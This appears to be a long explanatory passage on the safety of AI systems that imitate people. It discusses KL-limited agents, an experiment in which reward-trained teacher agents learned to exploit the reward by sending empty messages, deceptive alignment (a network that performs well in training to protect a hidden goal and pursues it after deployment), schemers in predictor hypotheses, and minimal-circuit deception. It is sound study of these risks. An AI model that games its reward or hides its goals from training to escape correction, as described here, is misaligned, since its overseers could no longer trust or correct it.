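The term K(v · ξ(h)) is the hardest to interpret. The target that determines when the search stops is v multiplied by the probability the imitator assigned to the whole history. Writing that number out exactly could take as many bits as the history itself. But v can be any value below the best, so the target can be rounded down to a power of two. This reduces the achievable success by at most half, and a few dozen bits are enough to specify the rounded target even for a history of a billion bits.

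The amount of training data does not appear in the bound either. More data only means that the simpler events have already happened, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone last month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses only the step count, since reaching step T is always a new event and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

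Powers of two show how slowly the description of the next new event can grow without an absurdly long wait. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion steps it is 2⁴⁰. The exponent 20 has five binary digits and the exponent 40 has six. So a million times as much experience adds about one bit to the description of the next such event, and the wait for it is never longer than the agent's life so far. An agent that can wait can match the imitator perfectly until then, which uses none of its permitted divergence, and behave differently afterwards. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem because their cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

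### Sampling from an imitator and optimizing against it

An agent can stay close to an imitator that is close to a person, and still be very far from the person. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the person is a coin that always lands tails, and the imitator gives heads a probability of 1 percent. The person's divergence from the imitator is small, which is the best that training on a record can achieve. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, as in the earlier sabotage example.

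How much this matters depends on how people use the imitator. If they sample from it, it lands heads one time in a hundred. If they train an agent with a reward for heads, the agent can land heads every time while diverging from the imitator by only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Making an action certain requires a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability the imitator gave it. Suppose a harmful policy takes 40 bits to describe and has a probability of about one in a trillion after some new event. A fleet of sampled imitators that met a million new events a day would have about a one in a million chance per day of following that policy. An optimizer could follow it every time with a divergence of about 28 nats.

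The theorem is therefore much more worrying for agents trained against an imitator than for imitators that simply act, but it does not show that sampling from an imitator is safe. It gives a lower bound on the probability of one policy, whereas showing that sampling is safe would require an upper bound on the combined probability of all harmful policies. A thousand harmful policies with a probability of one in a million each have a combined probability of one in a thousand. An operator can also optimize without any training, by drawing a thousand answers and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand will be among them about 63 percent of the time, and the operator will keep it if it scores highest.

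A new situation will often confuse the agent about reward less than it confuses the imitator about people, because a goal can still apply where habits give no guidance. For example, the rules for winning at chess apply to a position nobody has ever played, although no record shows how a particular person would play it.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence makes things worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are best for its reward, even when the distance is measured from a perfect copy of a trusted person. With a limit of 0.01, the agent can take a harmful action 1 percent of the time even if the person would never take it. A finite limit on KL divergence from the person would rule this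 out, but nobody has the person's policy to measure it from. In theory, Cohen and colleagues' earlier cautious imitator would restore the guarantee, because its probabilities never exceed the person's as long as the true model is in its top set of models.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. In simulated conversations between a teacher and a student, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent could not stray too far from. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

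The experimenters first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence on each token, but could not make it work. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They then designed the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

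The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages, although a pleasant teacher would presumably have got pleasant replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many more replies fitted into one conversation if both sides stayed silent. The agent used much of its budget on the first few turns to start the silence. It needed almost none after that, because a predictor that has just seen several empty turns gives another a high probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for an agent to change the spacing or reliably get the student to stay silent too, but the agent still used nearly all of it moving towards the same behaviour.

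The experimenters had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex and less predictable than the 10-nat agent in 71 percent of pairs, and than the 20-nat agent in 96 percent.

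With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess, since they did not count such conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of the people who wrote the data than from that of the model that imitates them, as in the coin example.

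They also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total divergence allowed. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence allowed per token had halved. A one-off divergence produces a lasting change in behaviour, which continues for longer in a longer conversation. This fits a participant's suspicion, in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain longer plans. Under such a penalty, a model could still write excellent prose that concludes in favour of cheating on its task.

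The experiment confirms that simple, unhuman behaviour can be reached with only a small change to a real predictor, and that reward training can find it. It does not test the claim that policies close to the maximum reward are simple in general. Silence was simple and happened to earn a high reward, but a plan for taking control of one's own reward might be far from simple for a real network. In the theorem, such a plan has a short description because a few lines of code can specify a search through all possible plans, and Solomonoff induction ignores how long the search would take. A trained network, however, has to produce its next token in a fixed amount of computation. The conversations also contained no unprecedented event, so the experiment shows how an agent exploits the probability an imitator still gives to unhuman behaviour, but not that novelty increases that probability.

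### Guesses that turn into evidence

An imitator can also mislead itself when nobody is optimizing against it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. A predictor trained on this record initially gives each box an even chance of holding the prize. After the expert opens box 1, the predictor correctly predicts, with certainty, that the prize is inside.

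When the same predictor acts, it opens box 1 or box 2 at random, each half the time. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone in the record who opened a box found one. The true chance is one half, but the predictor treats its own guess as if an expert had made it.

To see the error in symbols, let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. Ordinary updating gives

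P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor should be included when the expert chose the box, because the expert's choice depended on θ. When the imitator chose without knowing θ, its choice carries no information about θ, so the factor should be dropped. The belief about the prize then stays at one half until the box is opened. Ortega and colleagues show that, under broad conditions, an imitator that drops this factor for its own past actions will approach the expert's behaviour as it learns from the results of its actions.

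But dropping the right factor requires knowing what caused what. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would determine where the prize was, yet a record of boxes and contents would look exactly the same. The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything the expert saw, or if it can infer the hidden fact from its own observations.

The people in Cohen's house would always know things that the record leaves out, such as whether a message is a hoax. Suppose an imitator receives a message saying that it is a copy in charge of other copies, and the first line it samples from its probabilities happens to be a joke. In the record, people who joked about alarming messages usually had good reason to think the messages weren't serious. The imitator's own joke therefore counts as evidence that this message isn't serious, and it will go on to act like someone who knows that,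 even though nobody ever had that knowledge. A cautious first line, which it could also have sampled, might have led it to act quite differently.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder case in language models. A model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own answer as evidence that Maxwell is the author and defends it.

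They also identify a related error that occurs when operators ask a predictor for the actions of someone who succeeds. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. The predictor learns from players who choose at random. Of those players, one in eight plays three diamonds and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. When asked to act like a winner, the predictor therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win every time. The error occurs because the predictor chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random, like those of the players it learned from.

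A larger model trained on more data of the same kind would still make both errors, because neither comes from poor prediction. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the predictor on its own actions and their results removes both. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from one third to one half after the first retraining, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. They prove that the process approaches the best possible play, and small experiments with networks on simple games showed the same trend. This remedy is awkward for someone who wants a copy of a person, because the random players never improved and the retrained predictor ends up playing like none of them. Ortega and colleagues suggest instead that an expert who can see the hidden facts correct the imitator during training. This keeps the expert's behaviour as the standard, but the expert has to be available.

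### Copying someone who learns

People also deal with new situations by learning. Someone who is out of their depth in a new job may be good at it within a year. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a model trained to imitate people cannot reproduce this learning once its weights are frozen. The model may be good at imitating a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, which many others have written about. But it would not reproduce the process by which that person might spend years building up a field that is missing from the training data.

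Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q network, a program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict this program's moves by watching it improve from random play over a million steps. The operators then freeze the transformer's parameters and let the transformer play. Byrnes does not expect it to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than anything it has seen, as a real learner might. The original program improved through many changes to its parameters, each building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to imitate that process using only its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads.

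Byrnes concedes that Solomonoff induction would succeed, because its candidate models include the learning program being imitated. A trained transformer can compute a much narrower set of things in one pass, and Byrnes thinks the learning program is far outside that set. Byrnes therefore expects the realizability assumption to fail badly for a real network in situations where a person would need months to adapt. But Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate brief learning from the text in front of it, so an imitator might still cope with an unfamiliar situation that lasts only an afternoon.

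A natural reply is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person must learn too. In the comments on Byrnes's post, one participant suggested that a model could do this without changing its parameters. It could write notes on what it has worked out and read them later, and its stored activations for those notes could serve much the same purpose as changed parameters. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model whose training data contain no linear algebra is given textbooks on the subject and unlimited paper. Each time it produces a token, it has to make sense of eigenvectors in a single pass without already understanding matrices, and its own notes are only more text of the same kind as the textbooks. The participant thought that a model might learn to write explanations it could absorb quickly, and that nobody had ruled this out.

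Another commenter blamed the transformer instead of imitation. A transformer with a given number of layers can carry out only about that many successive learning steps in one pass, regardless of its training or how much text it reads. A network that carries a large memory forward from step to step has no such limit. Byrnes agreed that such a network could imitate a learner in principle, but strongly doubted that training would ever produce one that was practical to run. Someone else reported training a small network with memory to imitate 50 rounds of a standard method for choosing between slot machines, and said it kept learning successfully up to round 100. That method only requires keeping a few running totals, so the result is little evidence that a network could imitate a person learning a profession.

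Byrnes proposed an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. Researchers would record a learner, stop recording well before it has finished improving, and check whether an imitator trained on that record keeps improving past the point where the record ends. One commenter cited a published result as an example of such continued improvement, but later agreed that the graph did not show it. The imitator had improved faster than its teacher, but it had probably seen the teacher's later, better play in training, so it could have learned the good strategy without learning how to discover one. The abilities of language models that developers have also trained with rewards do not settle the question either, because those models are no longer pure imitators.

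If Byrnes is right, the copies in Cohen's plan would come to behave differently from the people they copy, even if they started out perfect. A person who managed other copies for a year would become an expert at it, while a copy whose parameters are frozen would still be working from notes, like Dai's programmer with amnesia. Developers have a strong incentive to fix this because, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, most current AI systems remember nothing from one conversation to the next. They could keep updating the copy's parameters as it works. But unless the updates also aim to match a person, some other goal will gradually shape the copy, and a guarantee about imitators will no longer apply to it.

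If the reply is right instead, the copy will learn as a person does, and a faithful copy will also change as a person does. To check this, we would need to know how a year of managing copies of oneself changes a person's judgement and values, and nobody in the house has done that work for a year.

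## Which algorithm would the search find?

Many algorithms can fit the same record of human actions, and training produces one of them. Whether the resulting AI would change as a person does after a year of unfamiliar work depends on which algorithm it has learned.

Safety researchers worry most about mesa-optimizers, which are learned algorithms that themselves search for plans or actions that serve some goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), where they asked when training produces a mesa-optimizer and how closely its goal would match the score that the training improves. An AI that imitates people can hardly avoid some planning, because people plan. Since 2019, researchers have found planning inside a few trained networks. In the 2019 discussion of the household, Cohen supposed that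 the whole point of imitating humans is to get a "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive mesa-optimizer", because that is what humans are.

A network that imitates people can use planning in two ways. It can model the planning of the people it imitates, working out what the household wants and how the household would try to get it. Or it can plan toward a goal of its own, and predict people accurately because doing so currently serves that goal. Both networks could match the record of human actions, but they would behave differently as soon as imitating people stopped serving the second network's goal.

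### A takeover would be a poor imitation

Cohen and Hutter first argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, because training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects training to produce such a different result should carefully explain each step that would lead to it.

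The two facts about people don't support this equally well. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has been able to, so we can't tell from this what people would do if they could. The fact about extinction depends less on ability, because most people would not want their families and friends to die, however much power they had. That is still a guess, since nobody has had that much power. Even if it is right, an imitator could keep everyone alive and rule them.

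A bigger problem is that a good training score establishes good imitation only in situations like the recorded ones. An imitator that matched its demonstrator for ten years and then seized control would have passed every comparison anyone made before the seizure. Even a guarantee that errors are very rare might not be enough. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a rare error can be catastrophic if something selects when it happens.

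Cohen could reply with a theorem he mentioned in 2019 about the ideal version of the household proposal. After enough data, the predictor's probabilities for all future events, from the next keystroke to a betrayal ten years away, come within any chosen margin of the true ones. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it applies only to the continuation of the same stream of experience. Operators who gave the copies new work would be starting a different stream.

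A more practical answer is that prediction errors rarely produce competent behaviour. Networks make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but a takeover would require thousands of actions, each suited to the ones before. An imitator whose predictions had merely become unreliable would be very unlikely to manage that. To depart from human behaviour in a dangerous way, it would need some source of competence other than copying people. Each of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut is about a possible source of such competence, so their opening argument is only as strong as those rebuttals.

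### Planning without the human limits

One algorithm the search might find is the unlimited planning that Krueger described in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. A rule such as "choose the plan that does most for the goal" is short. A description of how a person plans is longer, because it must also say that people look only so far ahead, overlook options, get tired, and stop when the result is good enough. If training favours simple explanations, the network might learn the short rule without these limits. Unlimited planning is dangerous for almost any goal. Cohen and colleagues note that making the highest long-term reward nearly certain requires extensive control over physical threats, including threats from people.

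Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. Mistakes in imitating a human might be harmless, and developers might restrict the network to algorithms that don't plan. But people often act on information that the imitator can't see, and without it the best-fitting algorithm may be nothing like the person.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the record is evidence against the shorter rule. Even people at their most thorough, agonising for hours over the wording of a paper or making ever smaller computer chips, don't act like planners who take over the world just to be sure. Suppose a model is 10,000 bits shorter because it leaves out the human limits, but gives each recorded keystroke half the probability that an accurate model does. It then loses one bit per keystroke, so its advantage is gone after 10,000 keystrokes, or about an hour of steady typing.

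The network might instead learn that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few, because the recorded actions in those few happened to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter find this curiously cumbersome, since such a model still needs an accurate account of people, plus a list of exceptions. Recording only optimal actions wouldn't be a feasible way to avoid the problem, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal. Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a messy system might settle on an explanation that merely resembles the right one. They answer that training evaluates each explanation by its own fit to the data, so if a small edit would improve an explanation, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that edit.

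Cohen made the main argument to Krueger in 2019. For any goal, a Bayesian predictor will consider the hypothesis that the person pursues it with superhuman planning. But that hypothesis predicts attempts to take over the world, and the record contains none, so the predictor rules it out at once. Krueger thought this was a very good argument and was still deciding how decisive it was. But Krueger had been picturing a neural network, which seems to learn in occasional leaps, with something like memorization in between. Such a network might learn to plan in one leap and learn the heuristics and restrictions that make planning human later. Krueger expected "a dangerous window of time" between the two.

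In ordinary imitation training, that window does no damage by itself, because nobody carries out the network's predictions. The computer scores them against the record and discards them. If training continues, it penalises predictions that ignore the missing limits until the network has learned them. The network can learn only the limits that affected what people did, though. If every task in the house ends by the evening, the recordings contain very little evidence about whether the household would sacrifice this year for the next decade. The developers might also stop training too early, or a planner that forms during the window might change the effect of the remaining training.

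Another participant in the 2019 discussion described how that last possibility could come about. The network begins as a jumble of heuristics and eventually has to become more like an agent to mimic people. The first agent to form will have values that only roughly match theirs. Further training could correct those values, but the participant thought it more likely to leave them alone and make the agent better at working out what people do and copying it. Cohen's reply to Krueger wouldn't apply to such an agent, because while it can't yet succeed, it has no reason to try anything that would show up as a bad prediction.

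### An imitator with its own reasons

Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer has a goal its developers did not intend, and its model of the world includes the fact that training changes its parameters when it performs badly. It therefore performs well during training, which protects the goal, and pursues the goal after deployment.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation, and that the paper says only that deceptive alignment might happen. Hubinger holds that the reasoning applies to every kind of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter therefore wrote out a version of the argument that applies to imitators, in which a planner inside the network reads the input and controls the output. The planner must believe that it is part of a program running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs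 during training will change its parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the outside world.

They doubt that training would produce these beliefs. A planner inside a predictor exists because it improves the current prediction. To do that, it only needs to model how its choices affect the rest of the computation, up to the point where the prediction comes out. None of its choices ever had a visible effect after that. Cohen and Hutter agree that a good predictor of people has to know a lot about the Earth, including its computers. But a planner has to compare actions, most of which it will never take. To scheme, it would need a way to work out what would happen on Earth if a particular computer were in a different state, and they count this as extra complexity. The facts of physics also don't determine which part of the world the planner should treat as itself. Current planning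 programs work without identifying any part of the world as themselves.

How much complexity this adds is uncertain. Demski argued that an accurate model of a task as rich as predicting text already has to represent agents with goals and the workings of the world. A scheming planner could reuse those representations, so a short piece of added code might be enough to turn an honest model into a treacherous one. If the addition took 30 bits, it would make the model a billion times less likely before any data is considered. But the planner could make up for that by predicting slightly better, since 30 bits spread over a million words is only 0.00003 bits per word. Neither side has shown whether a scheming planner would predict people any better than an honest model does.

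Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that even if such a planner arose, gradient descent should gradually remove it. The network must also contain an inner imitator, a part that computes what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves the inner imitator's answer, so replacing the planner with a constant "yes" would make the network simpler without making its predictions worse. Using the planner's parameters for something else, such as spotting exceptions, would make the predictions better. The planner can't prevent its removal, because training would immediately penalize any choice other than approving.

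A small calculation shows how far the gradient alone would go. Suppose the planner approves the inner imitator's answer with probability 1 − δ, and that when it doesn't approve, the network gives the recorded action no chance at all. If p is the probability that the inner imitator gives to the recorded action, the loss is

−log(1 − δ) − log p.

Networks usually set a probability like 1 − δ by passing an adjustable number z through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. The slope of the loss with respect to z is then −δ, so training pushes z upwards 100,000 times more weakly when the planner withholds approval one time in a million than when it does so one time in ten. Training makes the planner approve more reliably, but this pressure fades long before the planner is gone.

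The remaining pressure to remove the planner would have to come from competition for parameters or from a penalty on large ones. Developers often use such a penalty, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step unless updates from the data offset it. If the penalty shrinks a parameter by one part in 100,000 per step, and the parameter has no effect on the predictions, it loses about 63 percent of its value over 100,000 steps. But the planner's parameters do have some effect, because the answers depend on its approval. Training would have to gradually replace a planner that concludes "yes" with a fixed "yes", without making the predictions worse along the way.

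Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. The inner imitator and the planner might share parameters, especially in networks that use the same parameters several times. Even then, they expect the planner to decay. Similarly, if developers train a network to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, then stop giving it recordings, it will get worse at naming artists as its parameters adapt to pictures.

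In the 2019 discussion, one participant had drawn the opposite conclusion. They argued that a deceptive planner would imitate people in training whatever its goal was, so the updates would make it smarter without changing the goal. Both sides can agree that training doesn't correct such a goal, but Cohen and Hutter argue that training doesn't maintain it either.

Hubinger and four co-authors later moved partly towards the optimistic view of predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They judged that training a language model only to predict text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. They also thought prediction was the easiest objective they knew of to get a model to pursue, because it is so simple. But they added that no one can safely do anything with a model knowing only that it was trained to predict, since its behaviour away from the training data could be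 arbitrary. They hoped that inspecting the network would provide the missing information.

### Hypotheses with schemers in them

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the scheming could happen inside one of the hypotheses of a predictor that resembles Solomonoff induction. Some of the predictor's candidate programs simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be using a predictor that favours short programs, and that their universe could be one of its candidates. So they broadcast a stream of data, chosen at random from the sort of world where a predictor's output would matter. Occasionally the stream exactly matches the records of a real world. The program that contains the beings then has a perfect record, and the predictor gives it significant weight. At a moment of their choosing, the beings deliberately send wrong data, and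 the imitator takes an action that serves their interests but that no person would take.

A program like that would need to be fairly short to have much weight. Christiano thought it might be, because the honest explanation is long. It has to specify the laws of physics and the exact place in the universe where someone collected the data. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to pick out the same place, so this adds the same length to both explanations. The beings' real advantage is that they choose only among important worlds that someone could exploit. But a hypothesis can leave out the beings and just specify that the data come from a random important and exploitable world. Cohen and Hutter think this hypothesis is much simpler. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that some such being has been feeding us our own lifetime of experience.

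The weak point of this reply is that the direct hypothesis has to define an important and exploitable world. Simulated beings could work that out, so a program that contains them wouldn't have to spell it out. But the beings would have to want to do all this, and Cohen and Hutter think few would bother with a scheme that takes so many resources and whose success they could never check. Nobody has written either program, so which is shorter is a matter of judgement. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, a Bayesian average would keep a little weight on the program containing the beings, as it does on the one that waits for the year 2040, while a search that keeps only its best model would drop it.

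No practical network can simulate a universe each time it predicts a word, and Christiano claimed only that the argument might hold for the systems people will build. A related argument from a later online exchange doesn't depend on another universe. An accurate model of a human brain takes a very large number of bits to describe. A planner that reasons well could infer a good deal about people from how they evolved and what they need, so it might fit the record with a shorter description than a direct model of the brain. If so, training that favours short descriptions would favour a planner that directs the imitation. One participant objected that such inferences take a lot of computation, which matters if training also favours speed. Another noted that language models of the time showed the opposite pattern. It was much easier to get good planning from them by having them imitate a person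 who plans than by making them solve a hard problem in order to predict someone.

Cohen and Hutter rebut three other arguments. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that a good predictor must choose what to think about, and that the part making those choices would seize resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation around it. In 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen imagined that a text imitator might take itself for the AI in a story about world conquest and continue the plot. They reply that human authors can describe a takeover without being able to write out steps that would work. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person working out how to achieve a goal must have that ability itself. They respond that a plan worked out inside a simulation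 has no effect until something carries it out.

Even six good rebuttals would not have satisfied Demski, who in 2021 criticised answering such arguments one at a time. Demski regards the stories about deception as illustrations of an underlying problem, which is that nobody has a strong argument that training won't produce a harmful mesa-optimizer. Refuting an illustration doesn't supply that argument. Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on those who expect disaster, which is reasonable if the question is whether disaster is likely. But an operator about to give real power to seven billion copies needs more than the lack of a good argument for disaster.

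### Small programs and fast programs

A positive argument would have to show that training favours honest predictors over schemers that fit the record equally well. Researchers have mostly tried to base one on a preference for small or fast programs. In 2019 Cohen expected strong optimization with a penalty on resource use to remove mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent ends near a point where no small change improves the score, and Cohen thought that with even a slight penalty for waste, a network at such a point would be a pure predictor. Dai asked whether relying on a search that finds only such points is safe, since a future method might do better and safe systems would have to compete with it.

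In *Open question* (2018), Christiano had already asked, more precisely, whether the smallest Boolean circuit that predicts a person to a given accuracy can be a "daemon", a schemer that predicts well only while that suits it. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, each of which works once per answer, so its size also measures how much computation it does. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon, because if a schemer has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit can skip the reasoning and start from the conclusion. Cohen and Hutter's constant "yes" rests on the same idea. The idea is hard to turn into a proof because the schemer's gates may be so tangled up with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could find the smaller one.

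In one counterexample that readers suggested, a circuit predicts what Christiano would say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to a limit k. The obvious design is a chain of k one-step simulators with a selector that picks the nth result. A smaller circuit omits the selector and always uses the last result. It makes no errors in training if Christiano has resolved never to change his answer after step n when the question might be a training question. On any other question, the simulated Christiano can use the remaining steps for something else. In Vanessa Kosoy's counterexample, the circuit predicts an opponent in a series of games, and the opponent behaves differently in the games used for training. In both cases, the person who supplies the data is already scheming, which an honest household would not do.

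In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive even without a scheming demonstrator. He considers a set of tasks such as labelling a new picture given some labelled examples. The fastest general method may be to train a small model on the examples and then run it. This method doesn't necessarily find the model that runs fastest, and for some task in the set it might find a deceptive one. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into a single large task that can begin as any of them. The smallest circuit for the large task still trains a model and runs it, so on some inputs it will find and run the deceptive model.

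This result assumes that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit works by searching for a model, and a case in which that search goes wrong. One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It shows that the problem for many tasks is equivalent to the problem for one, without solving either. Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would need to learn. Programmers use machine learning because they don't know the solution, but the smallest circuit could have good heuristics built in from the start. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see how a circuit could do better than something like gradient descent. Christiano later found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but thought the problem might come from the inner search instead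 of the preference for small circuits. If developers found a kind of search that was both safe and competitive, they might be able to get their models to use it internally too.

Demski's survey of the possible penalties was discouraging. A penalty on circuit size favours clever algorithms over a lookup table, which stores an answer for every input and plans nothing. A table for inputs of 100 bits needs about 10³⁰ entries, and clever algorithms need far fewer steps. A penalty can also combine length and time, for example by adding one bit for each doubling of the running time. But a brain has the same limited processing power for each thing a person says or does, so a penalty that lets a system keep working for a long time can't exclude human-like intelligence. A schemer could also spread its calculations thinly over the months it is in use.

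Several writers have since been more hopeful. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that favouring both speed and simplicity generally counts against deceptive mesa-optimizers, and doubts Hubinger's proof. *Deception I ain’t got time for that* (2022) also argues that a preference for speed makes deception less likely. The basic reason is that a deceptive program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, and an honest one doesn't. But *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that much of this reasoning lacks formal proof, and that how well it applies to neural networks is unclear.

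An honest imitator of people may run only slightly faster than one that also checks whether it is time to betray them. Suppose modeling the household's next keystroke takes a billion operations and the check takes a thousand. Dropping the check reduces the running time by about one part in a million. If the penalty is one bit for each doubling of running time, this reduces the penalty by about 0.0000014 bits. A penalty large enough to make that difference matter would create far more pressure to reduce the computation used to model the household, which is nearly all of the total.

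Standard training doesn't penalise time in this way. A typical network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on each word whether or not all of it is useful, and training doesn't reward it for finishing its reasoning early. The network's size limits how much computation it can do, and the penalty on large parameters acts more like a preference for simplicity. Cohen thought developers could fairly easily add stronger pressure against waste. They would still need a way to tell whether that pressure had removed a schemer or only made one more efficient.

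## Experiments that move imitators outside their training data

Experimenters can learn something about which algorithm a network contains by putting it in a situation missing from its training data. This is a weak way to detect a schemer, which would behave well whenever it recognised an experiment, but it can expose simpler mistakes. Researchers have found many such mistakes in imitators that drive, navigate and play games.

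Some of the experiments measure success, such as whether a car avoids collisions or a chess move is legal. Others measure resemblance, or how closely the imitator's actions match its demonstrator's. Measuring success is much more common, because most people who build imitators want a capable machine rather than a faithful copy.

### A brake light mistaken for a cause

Suppose a network learns to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on just after the driver presses the brake. A pedestrian steps out, and the driver brakes for forty frames. The light is off in the first frame and on in the other thirty-nine. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on predicts the driver correctly in thirty-nine of the forty frames without having to recognise the pedestrian. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so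 the network never brakes.

The dashboard light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means treating a cue that accompanies an action as the cause of that action. It can make an imitator perform worse when it receives more information. In the example, the network would have had to learn from the road if the dashboard had been covered.

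To produce this symptom deliberately, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations of simple control tasks and Atari games. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks made almost no errors on demonstrations withheld from training. When the networks controlled the tasks and games themselves, the one without this extra input approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The other network needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but scored fewer points.

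Wang and colleagues tested two imitators of the same design in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the path its car had just taken. The imitator with this history had the lower prediction error on driving data held out from training, 0.834 against 0.989, but drove worse in the game. It scored 145 for distance, against 269 for the other imitator, and averaged 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

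These results undermine the most common check on an imitator, which is to compare its predictions with recordings it has not seen. The demonstrator is still in control in those recordings, so the brake light predicts braking as well as it did in training. An operator who used this check to choose between imitators would have picked the one that drove worse. An imitator that copies its own last action also tends to repeat its mistakes, which brings it closer to the worst case of T²ε mistakes.

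One way to expose the confusion is to experiment on the cue. If someone switched the brake light on and off at random, a human driver would ignore it, and the recordings would then show that the light doesn't cause braking. De Haan and colleagues' method uses this principle. Each of n features of the situation either influences the demonstrator or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten features. They trained a single network that can base its actions on any of these sets while ignoring the other features. To find the best set, they either asked the demonstrator about situations where versions of the network acted differently, or ran the versions and compared their rewards.

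Asking the demonstrator took far fewer questions than DAgger, but someone has to be available to answer, as with the cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues. Comparing rewards needs no demonstrator, but it selects the version that performs best, so if a human driver pays attention to something useless, such as a lucky charm on the mirror, this method would remove that habit from the copy.

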